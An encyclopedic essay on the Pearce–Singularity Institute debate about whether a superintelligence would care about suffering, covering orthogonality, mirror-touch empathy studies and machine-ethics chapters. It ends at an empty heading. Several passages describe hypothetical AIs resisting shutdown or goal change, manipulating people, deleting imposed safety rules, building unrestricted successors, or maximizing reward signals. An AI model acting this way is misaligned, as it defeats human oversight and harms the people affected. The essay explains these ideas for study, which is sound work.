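# The debate between David Pearce and the Singularity Institute over whether superintelligence would be empathetic

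## The two camps and where they argued

Between 2011 and 2013, the British philosopher David Pearce argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others around the Singularity Institute in California about whether a superintelligence would care about the suffering it understood. A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind far more capable than any human. Pearce thought that such a mind would know what agony is like for the creature feeling it, and that nobody could know this fully and stay indifferent. Yudkowsky thought that a mind could predict and explain agony perfectly and still have no reason to prevent it, because it had other goals.

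Pearce argued that concern for others comes with understanding, at least in minds that can feel. Yudkowsky argued that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee such concern, so whoever builds a superintelligence has to get its goals right beforehand. Both were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to change human biology and abilities, and both took superintelligence seriously as a future possibility.

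### David Pearce

Pearce (born 1959) comes from a family of vegetarians, and his father was a Quaker. He won a scholarship to study Politics, Philosophy and Economics at Oxford but never finished the degree. From Brighton he runs a group of websites on transhumanism, drugs and the biology of mood. His best-known work, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, is a manifesto he self-published online in 1995.

Pearce proposes abolishing suffering in all sentient life, a programme usually called abolitionist transhumanism. He thinks people have a moral duty to do this, and that drugs, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and neurosurgery will together make it possible. He expects mental pain to be eliminated, as anaesthetics eliminated the pain of surgery. His proposal includes both farmed and wild animals, and he has since suggested that humans might reprogram predators and use contraception to limit the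 number of herbivores.

Pearce argues that the useful part of pain is the information it carries, such as the warning that keeps a child from burning its hands, and that a pleasant state could carry the same information. People would feel very well nearly all the time, and feeling somewhat less well would warn them that something was wrong. He calls this "information-sensitive gradients of bliss". His ethics is a form of negative utilitarianism, which puts reducing suffering ahead of promoting happiness.

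In 1998 Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later worked at Oxford. The association took the name Humanity+ in 2008. Bostrom later formulated the thesis that Pearce's opponents relied on most, so the two camps were connected from the start.

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) applied his abolitionism to superintelligence, which he expects to grow out of human beings. In the abstract of the printed chapter, "biohackers" use narrow AI (software good at one kind of task) to find and correct faults in the human genome. They start with single genes and work up to hundreds at a time, and each improvement helps with the next. The end point is what he calls full-spectrum superintelligence, which he defines in *An Organic Singularity* as "a seamless mastery of the formal and subjective properties of mind".

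### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky helped found the institute in 2000. He signed a long paper on the design of general intelligence (Yudkowsky 2002) as a research fellow of the "Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Inc.", which is why people in the debate often write SIAI. The word "singularity" has had several meanings, but the one that mattered at the institute was the intelligence explosion, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. The idea is that an AI good enough to improve its own design would become better at improving it, and might soon far surpass humans.

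The institute wanted any such AI to be Friendly, capitalized to mark a technical term. In Yudkowsky's sense, a Friendly AI has goals that are good for humanity and that stay good while the AI rewrites itself. The term refers to the AI's goals rather than its manners, so a charming AI could still be unfriendly in this sense. Much of the institute's research was about how to keep the goals good, because a system that can change its own code could in principle also change its goals.

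Early in 2013 the institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), so "SIAI" in earlier threads and "MIRI" in later ones refer to the same organisation. The longest exchange with Pearce began a few weeks after the change.

Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, a public forum about human reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its regular readers had already picked up a good deal of vocabulary from his essays, so Pearce had to use that vocabulary or argue against it.

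### The vocabulary of the dispute

A *utility function* is a rule that scores outcomes and so determines what an agent tries to bring about. A car's route planner has something like one. It scores routes by minutes when set to find the fastest one, and if the driver switches it to avoid tolls, it picks another road using the same map and search method. Yudkowsky's side thought minds in general worked this way, with goals separate from the skill used to pursue them.

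*Instrumental rationality* is the skill of choosing the actions that best serve one's goals, given one's beliefs. A burglar who finds out when the neighbours go on holiday, brings the right tools and parks round the corner is instrumentally rational, whether or not he ought to be burgling anyone. When people on LessWrong called something rational, they usually meant this or *epistemic* rationality, which is having true beliefs.

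*First-person facts*, which philosophers also discuss as qualia, are facts about what an experience is like for the one who has it. A dentist who has never had toothache may know every nerve involved and still not know how toothache feels. Pearce counts how it feels as a fact about the world like any other, so he regards a mind that lacks this knowledge as ignorant of something. Much of the debate is about what follows from that.

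In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) set out the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means. Bostrom pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where nearly every point stands for a possible agent. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, so knowing an agent's position on one axis doesn't help you predict its position on the other.

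Bostrom qualified the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay clever for long. The thesis also concerns what is possible, and Bostrom added that it does not guarantee that engineers could easily give a superintelligence a particular goal.

Bostrom's definition of intelligence is more important to the dispute with Pearce. He meant roughly instrumental rationality, meaning skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. To show how little this includes, he used the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a future Tuesday. This man would choose great suffering next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought the preference irrational. Bostrom did not need to disagree, because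 his thesis required only that the man might still be a superb planner.

Bostrom treated morality the same way. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them has to act on them, the orthogonality thesis could survive, because a machine might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp such facts. This large concession means that Bostrom's thesis and a version of Pearce's claim could both be true. Pearce could say that a planner without the faculty is not a full-spectrum superintelligence, and Bostrom could agree and still worry about the planner. Bostrom said he cared about intelligence in the narrow sense because that concept is more useful for working out what a powerful system would do.

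The standard example is the *paperclip maximizer*, or Clippy, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Paperclips stand in for any goal that leaves people out. Bostrom's other examples were counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever, and he thought such goals would be easier to build into an AI than anything like human values. The machine could be dangerous without malice. It has a reason to prevent people from switching it off or giving it a kinder goal, because either would result in fewer paperclips. Human beings also take up matter and energy that could go into paperclips. Intelligence makes the machine better at pursuing its goal in all these ways. Nothing described so far gives it a reason to stop, and the dispute with Pearce is about whether understanding its victims would.

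The rival position is the convergence thesis, on which sufficiently intelligent minds would tend towards the same goals. Its best-known critic at the time was Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Bostrom also worked. His *General purpose intelligence* (2012) defends a slightly narrowed orthogonality thesis, which leaves out goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for an agent to use. Armstrong argued that if convergence holds, someone trying to build a superintelligence that shares their goal would fail for nearly any goal, even if they knew about convergence and used every available trick to prevent it. He found this very unlikely. He also thought that the word "rational" made convergence more persuasive. It sounds plausible that all rational beings would come to share a morality, but much less plausible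 that all highly efficient algorithms would end up doing the same job. On this point he quoted an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

### The venues

The first thread began with a link to the website Pearce had made for *The Biointelligence Explosion*, an essay due to appear in a collection from the academic publisher Springer. Pearce thanked the poster and mentioned that the editors had asked him to help write the book's introduction. He worried that casual readers would not see how far the institute's idea of the Singularity differed from that of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and asked whether Kurzweil and Yudkowsky had ever debated each other directly. The one person who answered knew of no such debate. One reader objected that digital minds need not be the unconscious "zombies" of Pearce's essay, but much of the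 rest of the thread was about other matters, such as whether an exact copy of a person would be that person.

Armstrong posted his paper on LessWrong on 15 May 2012 and asked for comments. One reader challenged its argument against convergence, suggesting that a mind might need some general philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that this ability might lead every such mind to the same goal. The discussion soon came close to Pearce's position when someone proposed that an ideal philosopher might find every goal arbitrary except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain. Armstrong replied that nobody knew enough about the nature of philosophy to rule this out or to call it likely. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks convergence probable, but, as his critic quickly noticed, it is less consistent with his own claim that convergence is "very unlikely".

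On 18 March 2013, Armstrong posted the final text in a second thread, *Arguing orthogonality published form*, and reported that the journal *Analysis and Metaphysics* had accepted it for its December issue. The published version, *General Purpose Intelligence*, makes much the same case.

The Springer volume, *Singularity Hypotheses*, came out between the two Armstrong threads or close to the second, depending on which date is right. Pearce dates his essay to 2012 and the book to 2013, while other bibliographies give 2012 for both. Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart edited it. Pearce wrote chapter 11 and co-wrote the opening overview with three others. For the institute's side, Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, and Anna Salamon wrote the second chapter, on the evidence for an intelligence explosion. They too had first tried out their work on LessWrong, where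 Muehlhauser invited readers to comment in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*. A preprint was available by 31 March 2012.

The fullest exchange began in the comments on the *Decision Theory FAQ*, a long introduction to the theory of choice that Muehlhauser wrote with a co-author called crazy88 and posted on 28 February 2013. The FAQ didn't discuss animal suffering or superintelligent empathy, but one of its examples involved a woman named Jane choosing a burger. Pearce objected that Jane was irrational because she had ignored the cow's much stronger preference. Yudkowsky joined in, and the discussion moved from cows to paperclip maximizers and to whether happiness is desirable for every possible mind. The page eventually gathered 487 comments, many of them on unrelated points such as typos and Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle about choice.

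Later in 2013 the argument came up again under Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a study of how quickly a self-improving AI might gain ability. MIRI reprinted the study that year in a book by Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, built around their 2008 debate on the same question.

Yudkowsky, by his own account, had held something close to Pearce's view in his youth. Apart from him and Pearce, most of the people in these threads wrote under usernames such as Sarokrae and Kawoomba and spoke for themselves. Bostrom and Armstrong did not work for the institute either, though both were close to it in outlook. "The Singularity Institute's side" is therefore a loose label for a set of shared assumptions, which not everyone on the forum held. In the *Decision Theory FAQ* thread, one commenter complained that LessWrong's definition of rationality simply assumed that there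 were no moral facts for a rational mind to discover, but also rejected Pearce's claim that rationality means giving equal weight to every point of view.

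## Pearce's case that a superintelligence would feel what others feel

Pearce reaches the question of superintelligent empathy by asking how to make people less dangerous to each other. He thinks natural selection left them with a predisposition to harm outsiders, and he considers several ways of removing it. The drug MDMA (ecstasy) makes people affectionate, but it wears off quickly and may damage nerve cells, and he doubts that people would want to drug each other from early childhood. Raising levels of oxytocin, a hormone linked to trust, would leave people open to exploitation by anyone who had skipped the treatment. It could also make them more attached to their own group and more hostile to other groups.

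In the long term, Pearce would prefer to give everyone something like mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which seeing another person touched or hurt produces a similar sensation in the observer. Pearce says that someone with the condition who sees you cut yourself "is liable to feel a stab of pain as acutely as you do", and shares your pleasure in the same way. He thinks a generalized form of it would make deliberate unkindness practically impossible, and he takes it as a hint of what a superintelligence could do. He returns to this in "Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?", section 4.6 of the chapter's web version, which he has revised since 2012.

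Pearce concedes that benevolence and intelligence are at first sight "orthogonal concepts", and that nothing is obviously incoherent about a malevolent god or a callous superintelligence. Some sociopaths do well in IQ tests and know that their victims suffer. He answers that representing something is a matter of degree, and that representing the formal side of a mind (its structure and behaviour) is a different ability from representing what being that mind is like. A sociopath may be good at the first and poor at the second. Pearce thinks ordinary people have the same defect in a milder form. He regards it as a gap in their knowledge as well as a moral failing, so he expects a sufficiently intelligent mind not to have it.

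### Six criteria for full-spectrum superintelligence

Pearce calls intelligence a folk concept and thinks that anyone who defines it precisely is partly stipulating. He offers his own list of what full-spectrum superintelligence requires as provisional and incomplete:

1. It solves the binding problem. A brain handles the colour, edges and motion of a thing in different places, and yet the result is one experienced object in one experienced world, updated almost in real time.
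2. It has a self, or something that does the same job, so that the intelligence belongs to someone.
3. It can take other perspectives, including nested ones, such as what he believes she hopes they fear.
4. It can tell the important from the trivial.
5. It can find its way around, and solve problems in, many kinds of consciousness. These include dreams, psychedelic states, echolocation and kinds of experience that evolution has never put to use.
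6. It is good at matching patterns, following rules, and handling mathematics and language.

IQ tests measure the abilities in the sixth item, which Pearce calls "autistic" intelligence. He agrees that nobody could do higher mathematics or cure diseases without these abilities. But he complains that the tests leave out social understanding, even though he thinks the human species succeeded largely because it is good at simulating other people's points of view. The tests also contain no explicit standard of what is worth thinking about. He compares people who can instantly name the weekday of any date with Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, and argues that a theory of intelligence ought to explain the difference.

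Pearce expects faster computers to help only with pattern-matching and rule-following because he thinks the other five abilities depend on consciousness. In 2012 he saw no sign that decades of faster chips had brought digital computers any closer to consciousness. A machine can have a utility function that ranks outcomes, but in his view nothing matters to a machine that feels neither pleasure nor pain, so it doesn't really understand importance.

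To explain why speed would not help with unfamiliar kinds of experience, Pearce imagines a tribe of people blind from birth. One of them takes a drug that makes him see. He is rightly convinced that he has found something significant, but he cannot explain it to the others, and they could not work out what seeing is like through any amount of logic.

His argument about perspective-taking is weaker. People predict each other partly by imagining how things look from the other person's point of view. Pearce says an unconscious machine would have to work from physics instead, and calculating a person's behaviour atom by atom would take longer than the age of the universe. But he also admits that computers can predict people fallibly from regularities in their behaviour, which requires neither simulating their atoms nor sharing their feelings. He doesn't show how good such predictions could become.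 He grants that his case for the superiority of biological minds "isn't decisive", and thinks it safest to stay agnostic about whether machines will ever match human mind-reading.

### The argument from empathy

Pearce never set out his argument in numbered steps, but it comes down to four premises:

1. Intelligence includes representing the world adequately.
2. The world includes first-person facts.
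3. To represent another's pain fully is to feel it.
4. Whoever feels a pain will not wantonly cause it.

It follows that a mind with a full representation of the world would not wantonly hurt any creature that can feel.

Pearce's premise about intelligence is a definition. He defends it by saying that a mind permanently ignorant of a basic feature of the world can't be superintelligent, just as a mind ignorant of the second law of thermodynamics couldn't be. Bostrom used the word more narrowly, to mean skill at prediction and planning. Pearce himself twice writes that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is close to Bostrom's meaning. He tries to connect the two definitions by arguing that an AI could not outdo humans in every important field without understanding how they think and talk about their experiences. But that would give the AI a reason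 to understand people only as well as its plans require, much as a confidence trickster does. Pearce's case requires the AI to understand them fully, and for that he has to rely on his own definition.

Pearce's claim that first-person facts exist is a factual one, and his evidence for it is that people are in pain. He provisionally assumes that every mental state is identical with some physical state. If so, an agony happens at a particular place and time like any other event, and a complete science has to explain it. Yudkowsky's side could accept all of this, because the existence of such facts doesn't determine what a mind would do about them.

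The argument depends mostly on the claim that to represent pain fully is to feel it. As a claim about ordinary knowledge, this is empirical and looks too strong. Someone who had a toothache last year still knows roughly what it was like without being in pain now. Some evidence suggests that having felt pain helps people recognize it. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025) cites studies of people born unable to feel pain, who greatly underestimated other people's pain when they had no emotional cues. This suggests that past experience of pain matters to understanding it, but not that someone must be in pain at the time to understand it.

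Pearce could reply that a memory of toothache is a faded copy and so is not a full representation. That position is consistent, but it makes his claim true by definition, because "full" now means "felt". He does sometimes write this way, as when he says that anyone who supposes that your agony doesn't matter "hasn't adequately represented the first-person perspective in question". By that standard, no indifferent mind could be a counterexample, however much it knew, because its indifference would prove that it had missed something. The definition also gives no reason to expect the most powerful minds to represent pain in this way.

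The last premise, that whoever feels a pain will not wantonly cause it, is an empirical claim about motivation. Pearce supports it with the example of a hand in a fire. You pull the hand out at once, without working out how an "ought" could follow from an "is", because the urge to get away is part of the pain. He suggests that a superintelligence might, metaphorically, do the same for every suffering creature within its reach.

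But pulling your hand out of the fire is usually the only way to stop the pain. Someone who feels a stranger's pain can look away or leave instead of helping, and a mind that can redesign itself could switch the feeling off. People also put up with their own pain to get things they want more, as marathon runners do. The conclusion allows for this because "wantonly" covers only pointless or careless harm, but that also makes the conclusion weaker than it first sounds.

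Pearce himself noticed another gap in his argument. The fact that everyone seeks happiness doesn't imply that anyone seeks happiness for everyone, and he remarks that Genghis Khan was not trying to spread universal bliss. His answer is that a superintelligence would grasp all perspectives at once, which he thinks would remove its bias towards its own.

### Evidence from people who feel what they see

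People with mirror-touch synaesthesia are the nearest thing to a test of these claims about feeling and motivation. In *Prevalence, characteristics and a neurocognitive model of mirror-touch synaesthesia* (2009), which Pearce cites, Banissy, Cohen Kadosh and colleagues found the condition in 1.6% of a student sample. But the stab of pain Pearce describes sounds more like mirror pain, a related condition that affects about 20% of the population according to *Vicarious pain is an outcome of atypical body ownership*.

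The sensation often differs from what the other person feels. Ward, Schnakenberg and Banissy, in *The relationship between Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia and Empathy* (2018), showed about 400 people short videos of touching, scratching and injections, and asked what they felt and where. Most of those with strong mirror-touch felt a touch on the opposite side, as if facing a mirror, so when a finger touched the model's left cheek, they felt it on their own right cheek. When they watched someone scratching, they tended to feel scratched, whereas people without the condition who felt anything were more likely to feel itchy. The person was presumably scratching because of an itch, so the synaesthetes tended to feel the contact but not the itch that prompted it.

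Some mirror-touch synaesthetes also react when someone touches an object, which has no feelings or point of view to represent. Baron-Cohen, Robson and colleagues (2016), in *Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia Is Not Associated with Heightened Empathy*, sent videos to 44 synaesthetes, who reported touch on their own bodies when someone touched a fan, a lamp or a loudspeaker, though less than when someone touched a person. Ward and colleagues asked people where on their bodies they felt the touch to a fan. Those with strong mirror-touch tended to feel it in the hand or fingertip, as if they were doing the touching, which may explain the reaction to objects.

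Whether synaesthetes are more empathetic depends on the kind of empathy. *Mirror-touch synesthesia is linked with empathy* (Banissy and Ward, 2007), the first group study, tested ten of them. Their total scores on the Empathy Quotient, a standard questionnaire, were no different from other people's, but they scored higher on the part about emotional reactivity, or being affected by what others feel, with an average of 17.2 against 13.6.

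Baron-Cohen and colleagues suspected that this was a chance result from a small sample. They compared 46 mirror-touch synaesthetes with 46 people who had no synaesthesia and 36 who associate letters or numbers with colours. Participants completed the questionnaire, judged what people were thinking or feeling from photographs of their eyes, and named the emotions on photographed faces. The mirror-touch group did no better on any of these measures. It averaged 43 out of 80 on the questionnaire, not significantly different from the 48 averaged by people without synaesthesia, and it scored significantly lower on social skills. Only 23 of the 46 took the eyes test, which weakens the study, as does its reliance on people's own reports that they had the condition. Fewer than a third of the initial recruits confirmed those reports by completing the video task.

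In the same study, 41 of 135 recruits with mirror-touch also reported an autism diagnosis. The share is probably inflated because the researchers recruited partly through an autism database, but it is awkward for Pearce, who treats "autistic" intelligence and mirror-touch as near opposites and cites Baron-Cohen's earlier work for the idea that autistic people are "mind-blind". More recent research has questioned whether autistic people lack empathy. *Atypical emotion sharing in individuals with mirror sensory synaesthesia* (2024) describes an experiment in which autistic people could share a person's feeling but had trouble working out afterwards what the person had felt.

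Ward and colleagues answered Baron-Cohen with a stricter test for mirror-touch, based on how many of 14 videos of touch produced a tactile feeling. They then gave 103 people further tests. Those who scored higher for mirror-touch were more emotionally reactive and better at ranking faint expressions of anger and happiness. Both correlations were weak, at about 0.26, and only 25 people reached the suggested cut-off of seven videos. Mirror-touch scores were not linked to cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others think and intend.

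People with mirror-touch are probably somewhat more affected by other people's feelings, but there is little evidence that they understand other minds better in general. Their skill at reading faces slightly supports Pearce's case. But his argument requires mirror-touch to improve how people represent other points of view, and there is stronger evidence that it changes their emotional responses.

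#### From feeling to helping

The idea that people help because they feel the victim's pain goes back at least to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1759 that we imagine ourselves inside the body of a man on the rack and feel a weaker version of what he feels. Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes*. Participants watched what they believed was live video of a woman receiving an electric shock or a slap on the hand. They then had six credits, worth ten cents each if kept, and could give up any number of them. Each credit they gave up made her next shock or slap one point milder on a ten-point pain scale.

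The 13 people who said they had mirror pain gave up an average of 3.32 credits per trial, and the 18 others gave up 1.94. The first shock or slap averaged about 4 on a scale where 1 meant a simple touch. If the second would otherwise have been just as strong, people with mirror pain gave roughly enough to remove the pain, and the others gave roughly enough to halve it. The two groups did not differ on an empathy questionnaire, so a tendency to describe oneself as caring doesn't explain the result. The earlier *Enhanced self reported affect and prosocial behaviour* (2019) also found that people with mirror touch or mirror pain gave more money to another player in an economic game.

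This is the best evidence for Pearce's view that feeling someone's pain makes a person less willing to let it continue. But the sample was small, and helping required little of the participants. They also answered the question about mirror pain at the end of the experiment, when their generosity might have influenced how they described themselves, although the researchers already knew when they recruited them that seven were synaesthetes.

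Other evidence points the other way. *Atypical emotion sharing in individuals with mirror sensory synaesthesia* showed videos of people describing upsetting events to 20 people with mirror touch or mirror pain and 34 without. Viewers rated how upset the speaker was and how upset they were themselves. The two ratings differed by about one point on a ten-point scale in the first group and by nearly three in the second. Yet when participants recorded a message to the speaker, those with mirror sensations used fewer sympathetic phrases. The paper suggests that people who feel too much may withdraw to protect themselves. *Moderate similarity leads to empathic concern* (Salles, Fadel and Mograbi, 2023) found something similar in 87 people from the general population who watched an injured athlete. A strong sense of similarity to the athlete could bring personal distress as well as concern.

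*Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch*, a 2024 review, describes two theories of what causes mirror-touch, which may both be partly right. On the threshold theory, everyone's brain responds to the sight of touch, and in synaesthetes the response is strong enough to produce a sensation. Researchers have produced similar sensations in ordinary people by stimulating the part of the brain that handles touch, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to engineer the condition. On the self-other theory, synaesthetes have trouble distinguishing their own bodies from other people's. Ward and colleagues think the evidence favours this second theory.

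If they are right, mirror-touch is partly a mistake about whose body is whose, so it is an odd model for a mind that represents everything correctly. Pearce might answer that the sharp boundary between self and others is the mistake, since he calls the belief that the world centres on oneself a delusion. But a superintelligence without this delusion would still have to tell bodies apart to help anyone, for example to know whose hand was in a fire.

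### Benevolence and friendliness to humans

Pearce limits his conclusion to minds that can feel. He accepts that an unconscious machine might be extremely capable and treat sentient beings well or badly, depending on its program. It might convert the matter of the universe into utilitronium, a hypothetical substance arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, or into dolorium, the equivalent for suffering. It would not understand the significance of doing either. This is very close to the Singularity Institute's worry, and the argument from empathy does not address it. Pearce differs from the institute mainly in how likely he thinks the danger is. He considers human nature as it now stands the greatest threat to sentient life.

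Pearce also distinguishes benevolence from friendliness to humans. He argues that a superintelligence that understood every point of view would have no more reason to favour humans over other animals than to favour "Aryans" over other humans. He finds it unclear how such a mind could want "omnivorous killer apes" to go on existing in their present form. He says it might turn your matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel", but it "couldn't wantonly hurt you, whether by neglect or design".

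The institute wanted an AI whose goals were good for humanity, and many people would regard being turned into an angel without their consent as a catastrophe. Empathy would give them little protection, because feeling others' pain gives a mind no reason to avoid a change, or a death, that doesn't hurt. Pearce acknowledges that a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, seems committed to replacing all intelligent life with utilitronium. He leaves open what arrangement of matter a benevolent superintelligence would choose.

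Pearce calls timing the biggest problem with all his biological remedies. He expects billions of humans and animals to die before any of these remedies could work, and thinks messy political compromise will probably be unavoidable for centuries. The argument from empathy does not guarantee that minds which feel for others will arrive before powerful machines that feel nothing.

He also does not think that compassion makes humans safe in the meantime. Humanity, he writes, is "more likely to be wiped out by idealists than by misanthropes". His example is negative utilitarians, who share his view that reducing suffering comes first. He thinks that unless human nature changes, some of them might use bioweapons, nanorobots or AI to end suffering by ending life.

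## The Singularity Institute's chapters and the printed commentaries

Eden, Moor and colleagues edited *Singularity Hypotheses*, the Springer volume that contains Pearce's essay. People at the Singularity Institute wrote four of its twenty chapters. They used a definition of intelligence that leaves open what a mind wants, and argued that a very powerful machine with slightly wrong goals would be disastrous. The editors printed short critical replies to most of the chapters, including Pearce's.

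### Intelligence as efficient optimization

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) started from a survey by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had found that definitions of intelligence tend to converge on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Muehlhauser and Salamon called this "optimization power" and thought a definition of intelligence should also account for resources. If two agents are equally good at getting what they want, the one that needs far less time and computing power seems more intelligent. So they followed Yudkowsky and divided optimization power by the resources used, which makes an agent that needs ten times the resources to get the same result a tenth as intelligent. They called the result "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning skill at making the world match one's own preferences, whatever those are.

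The term "cross-domain" excludes specialized systems. IBM's Watson had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it would be helpless in a pond or if asked to do original science. The machine they had in mind could invent technologies, find its way around unfamiliar places and manipulate people with social skills it had learned. Under this definition, understanding people counts toward intelligence, but only as far as it is useful.

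Suppose a paperclip maximizer runs a steel company. It designs better alloys, outbids its rivals and persuades regulators, but feels nothing. If it could do as well in other fields without using enormous resources, Muehlhauser and Salamon would have to call it more intelligent than anyone on the company's board. Pearce has six criteria for full-spectrum superintelligence, and everyone on the board would do better than the maximizer on most of them. It would excel at the last, which covers pattern-matching, mathematics and language, and its success with regulators might earn it partial credit for perspective-taking. But it has no unified experience, no self and no access to other kinds of consciousness, and Pearce would say it can't tell the important from the trivial because nothing matters to it. He wrote that an AI devoted to paperclips would be "recognisably autistic rather than incomprehensibly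 alien".

The two sides could agree about everything the machine would do and still give these verdicts, so neither definition settles whether people should fear it. Muehlhauser and Salamon treat preferences as a given, so a high score doesn't imply benevolence. But this doesn't show that every combination of intelligence and preferences is possible. The institute needed a separate argument for that, such as Bostrom's for the orthogonality thesis. Muehlhauser and Salamon also wrote that a machine can reshape the world intelligently without being conscious, and gave chess programs as their example. This is weak evidence, because their definition excludes specialized systems like chess programs.

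The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the institute's Joshua Fox used a similar definition to argue that human-like minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds. They cited Legg's result that for any computable agent there are many others it can never learn to predict. This result is a problem for Pearce, whose ideal superintelligence understands every possible first-person perspective. He accepts that a computer with unlimited time and memory could simulate the behaviour of any process that can be put in digital form, so he can't easily exempt his ideal mind from Legg's result. He could distinguish knowing what it is like to be a creature from predicting what it will do, but that would weaken his case that empathy makes a mind more capable, which rests partly on how well people predict each other.

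### Muehlhauser and Helm on machine ethics

In November 2011, the editors posted an abstract of the next institute chapter, Muehlhauser and Helm's *The Singularity and Machine Ethics* (2011). The abstract begins with an AI that improves itself until nobody can stop it. If its goals differ from ours, the result could be disastrous, so one proposal is to make it want what we want while we still control it. But we find it hard to specify what we want. Muehlhauser and Helm's own copy of the full chapter, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), differs from the printed one only in minor ways.

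Muehlhauser and Helm first try to get rid of the word "intelligence". Laypeople associate it with being careful and socially competent, and think of dishonesty as its opposite. Muehlhauser and Helm suspect that people feel warmly about intelligence and so assume that other good qualities come with it. They see something similar in the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, who suggested that machines might be more moral than humans, partly because people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. They reply that the explanation probably lies in human brains and societies, which a machine would not share. They prefer the term "machine superoptimizer", and say that such a machine need not be honest, open to moral argument or even sentient.

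This is a better reply to Hall than to Pearce. Hall relied on a correlation among humans, whereas Pearce proposed a mechanism, feeling what others feel, and limited his claim to minds that have it. Muehlhauser and Helm cite a 2010 conference paper by Fox and Carl Shulman, "Superintelligence does not imply benevolence", but only in a list of works on the danger of an AI whose goals differ from ours, and they don't discuss its argument.

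#### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm then ask the reader to imagine an all-powerful genie that will return in fifty years and enforce one set of moral principles throughout the universe. If nobody has supplied a set by then, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory it hears. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. A golem told to polish a dish might keep polishing until the dish was as thin as paper.

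Two properties of Muehlhauser and Helm's genie make even a small mistake in its instructions dangerous. The first, which they call superpower, lets it use methods so effective that nobody would have thought to forbid them. The second, literalness, means it will follow a badly worded order even when the results become absurd, at which point a human servant would usually stop. They regard common sense as a set of adaptations that evolved in humans and that a designed mind might lack. People can normally correct a bad instruction once they see what it does, but the genie never accepts a correction, even one that would satisfy its own earlier desires.

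Muehlhauser and Helm first consider a machine designed to maximize pleasure, and find that the outcome depends on how the programmers define pleasure. Neuroscientists had come to think that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation. A machine that maximized pleasure in this sense could use drugs or surgery to add the gloss to everything people feel, or rewire them to get the greatest possible pleasure from lying motionless on the ground. If the programmers defined pleasure as any reward signal, the machine could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny digital minds, each setting its own signal to the highest number it could hold. They think most people would dislike these worlds, and conclude that pleasure is not the only thing people value.

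"Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" dismisses negative utilitarianism, Pearce's own view, in two sentences, arguing that a machine told to minimize human suffering would probably kill everyone painlessly. Pearce's chapter also warns that some negative utilitarians might do the same.

Other goals are no better. A machine that had to satisfy human desires might find it easier to change those desires, especially since they conflict. If programmers added rules outside the machine's goals, such as never harming humans, it would treat the rules as obstacles and might delete them or build a second machine without them. Rules written into its goals would depend on exact definitions of "harm" and "human". A machine that learned ethics from examples might learn the wrong pattern.

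These thought experiments are a good reason not to give a literal-minded machine a simple goal. They are less useful for deciding what is valuable, because they rely on the reader's dislike of the outcome, and Pearce could say that people who have never felt such bliss are poor judges of it. Muehlhauser and Helm also assume the point he disputes when they stipulate that the genie keeps its goal whatever it learns about its victims. Pearce accepts that an unconscious machine could do this, but not that a mind that feels its victims' pain could.

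#### Extrapolating human values

Muehlhauser and Helm cite psychological research as evidence that people don't know their own values well enough to write them down. In one experiment, men chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, and the researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most didn't notice the switch and readily explained a choice they hadn't made. One praised the woman's smile, though the face he had picked was solemn.

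Their solution is to give the machine the values people would have if they knew more and had more of the desires they wish they had. Yudkowsky had proposed a version of this, called "coherent extrapolated volition", in 2004. One of their examples is Anthony, a sociopath who reads about the psychology of altruism and wishes he wanted to help others. Unlike Pearce's sociopath, who has a gap in his knowledge, Anthony already has a wish about his own desires, which the machine would take into account. The proposal doesn't guarantee that other sociopaths would have such a wish.

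Muehlhauser and Helm hope that people's values would converge to some extent if everyone were better informed, though they list the extent as an open question. This is a weaker version of the convergence thesis, limited to humans, who already have much in common. It is therefore consistent with orthogonality, but it means the institute was also counting on knowledge to bring some minds closer together. A later article, *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism*, treats the chapter as a mainly negative result about the complexity of human values, and argues that having to state values precisely enough for a machine can help people choose an ethical system.

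### Yudkowsky on Friendly AI

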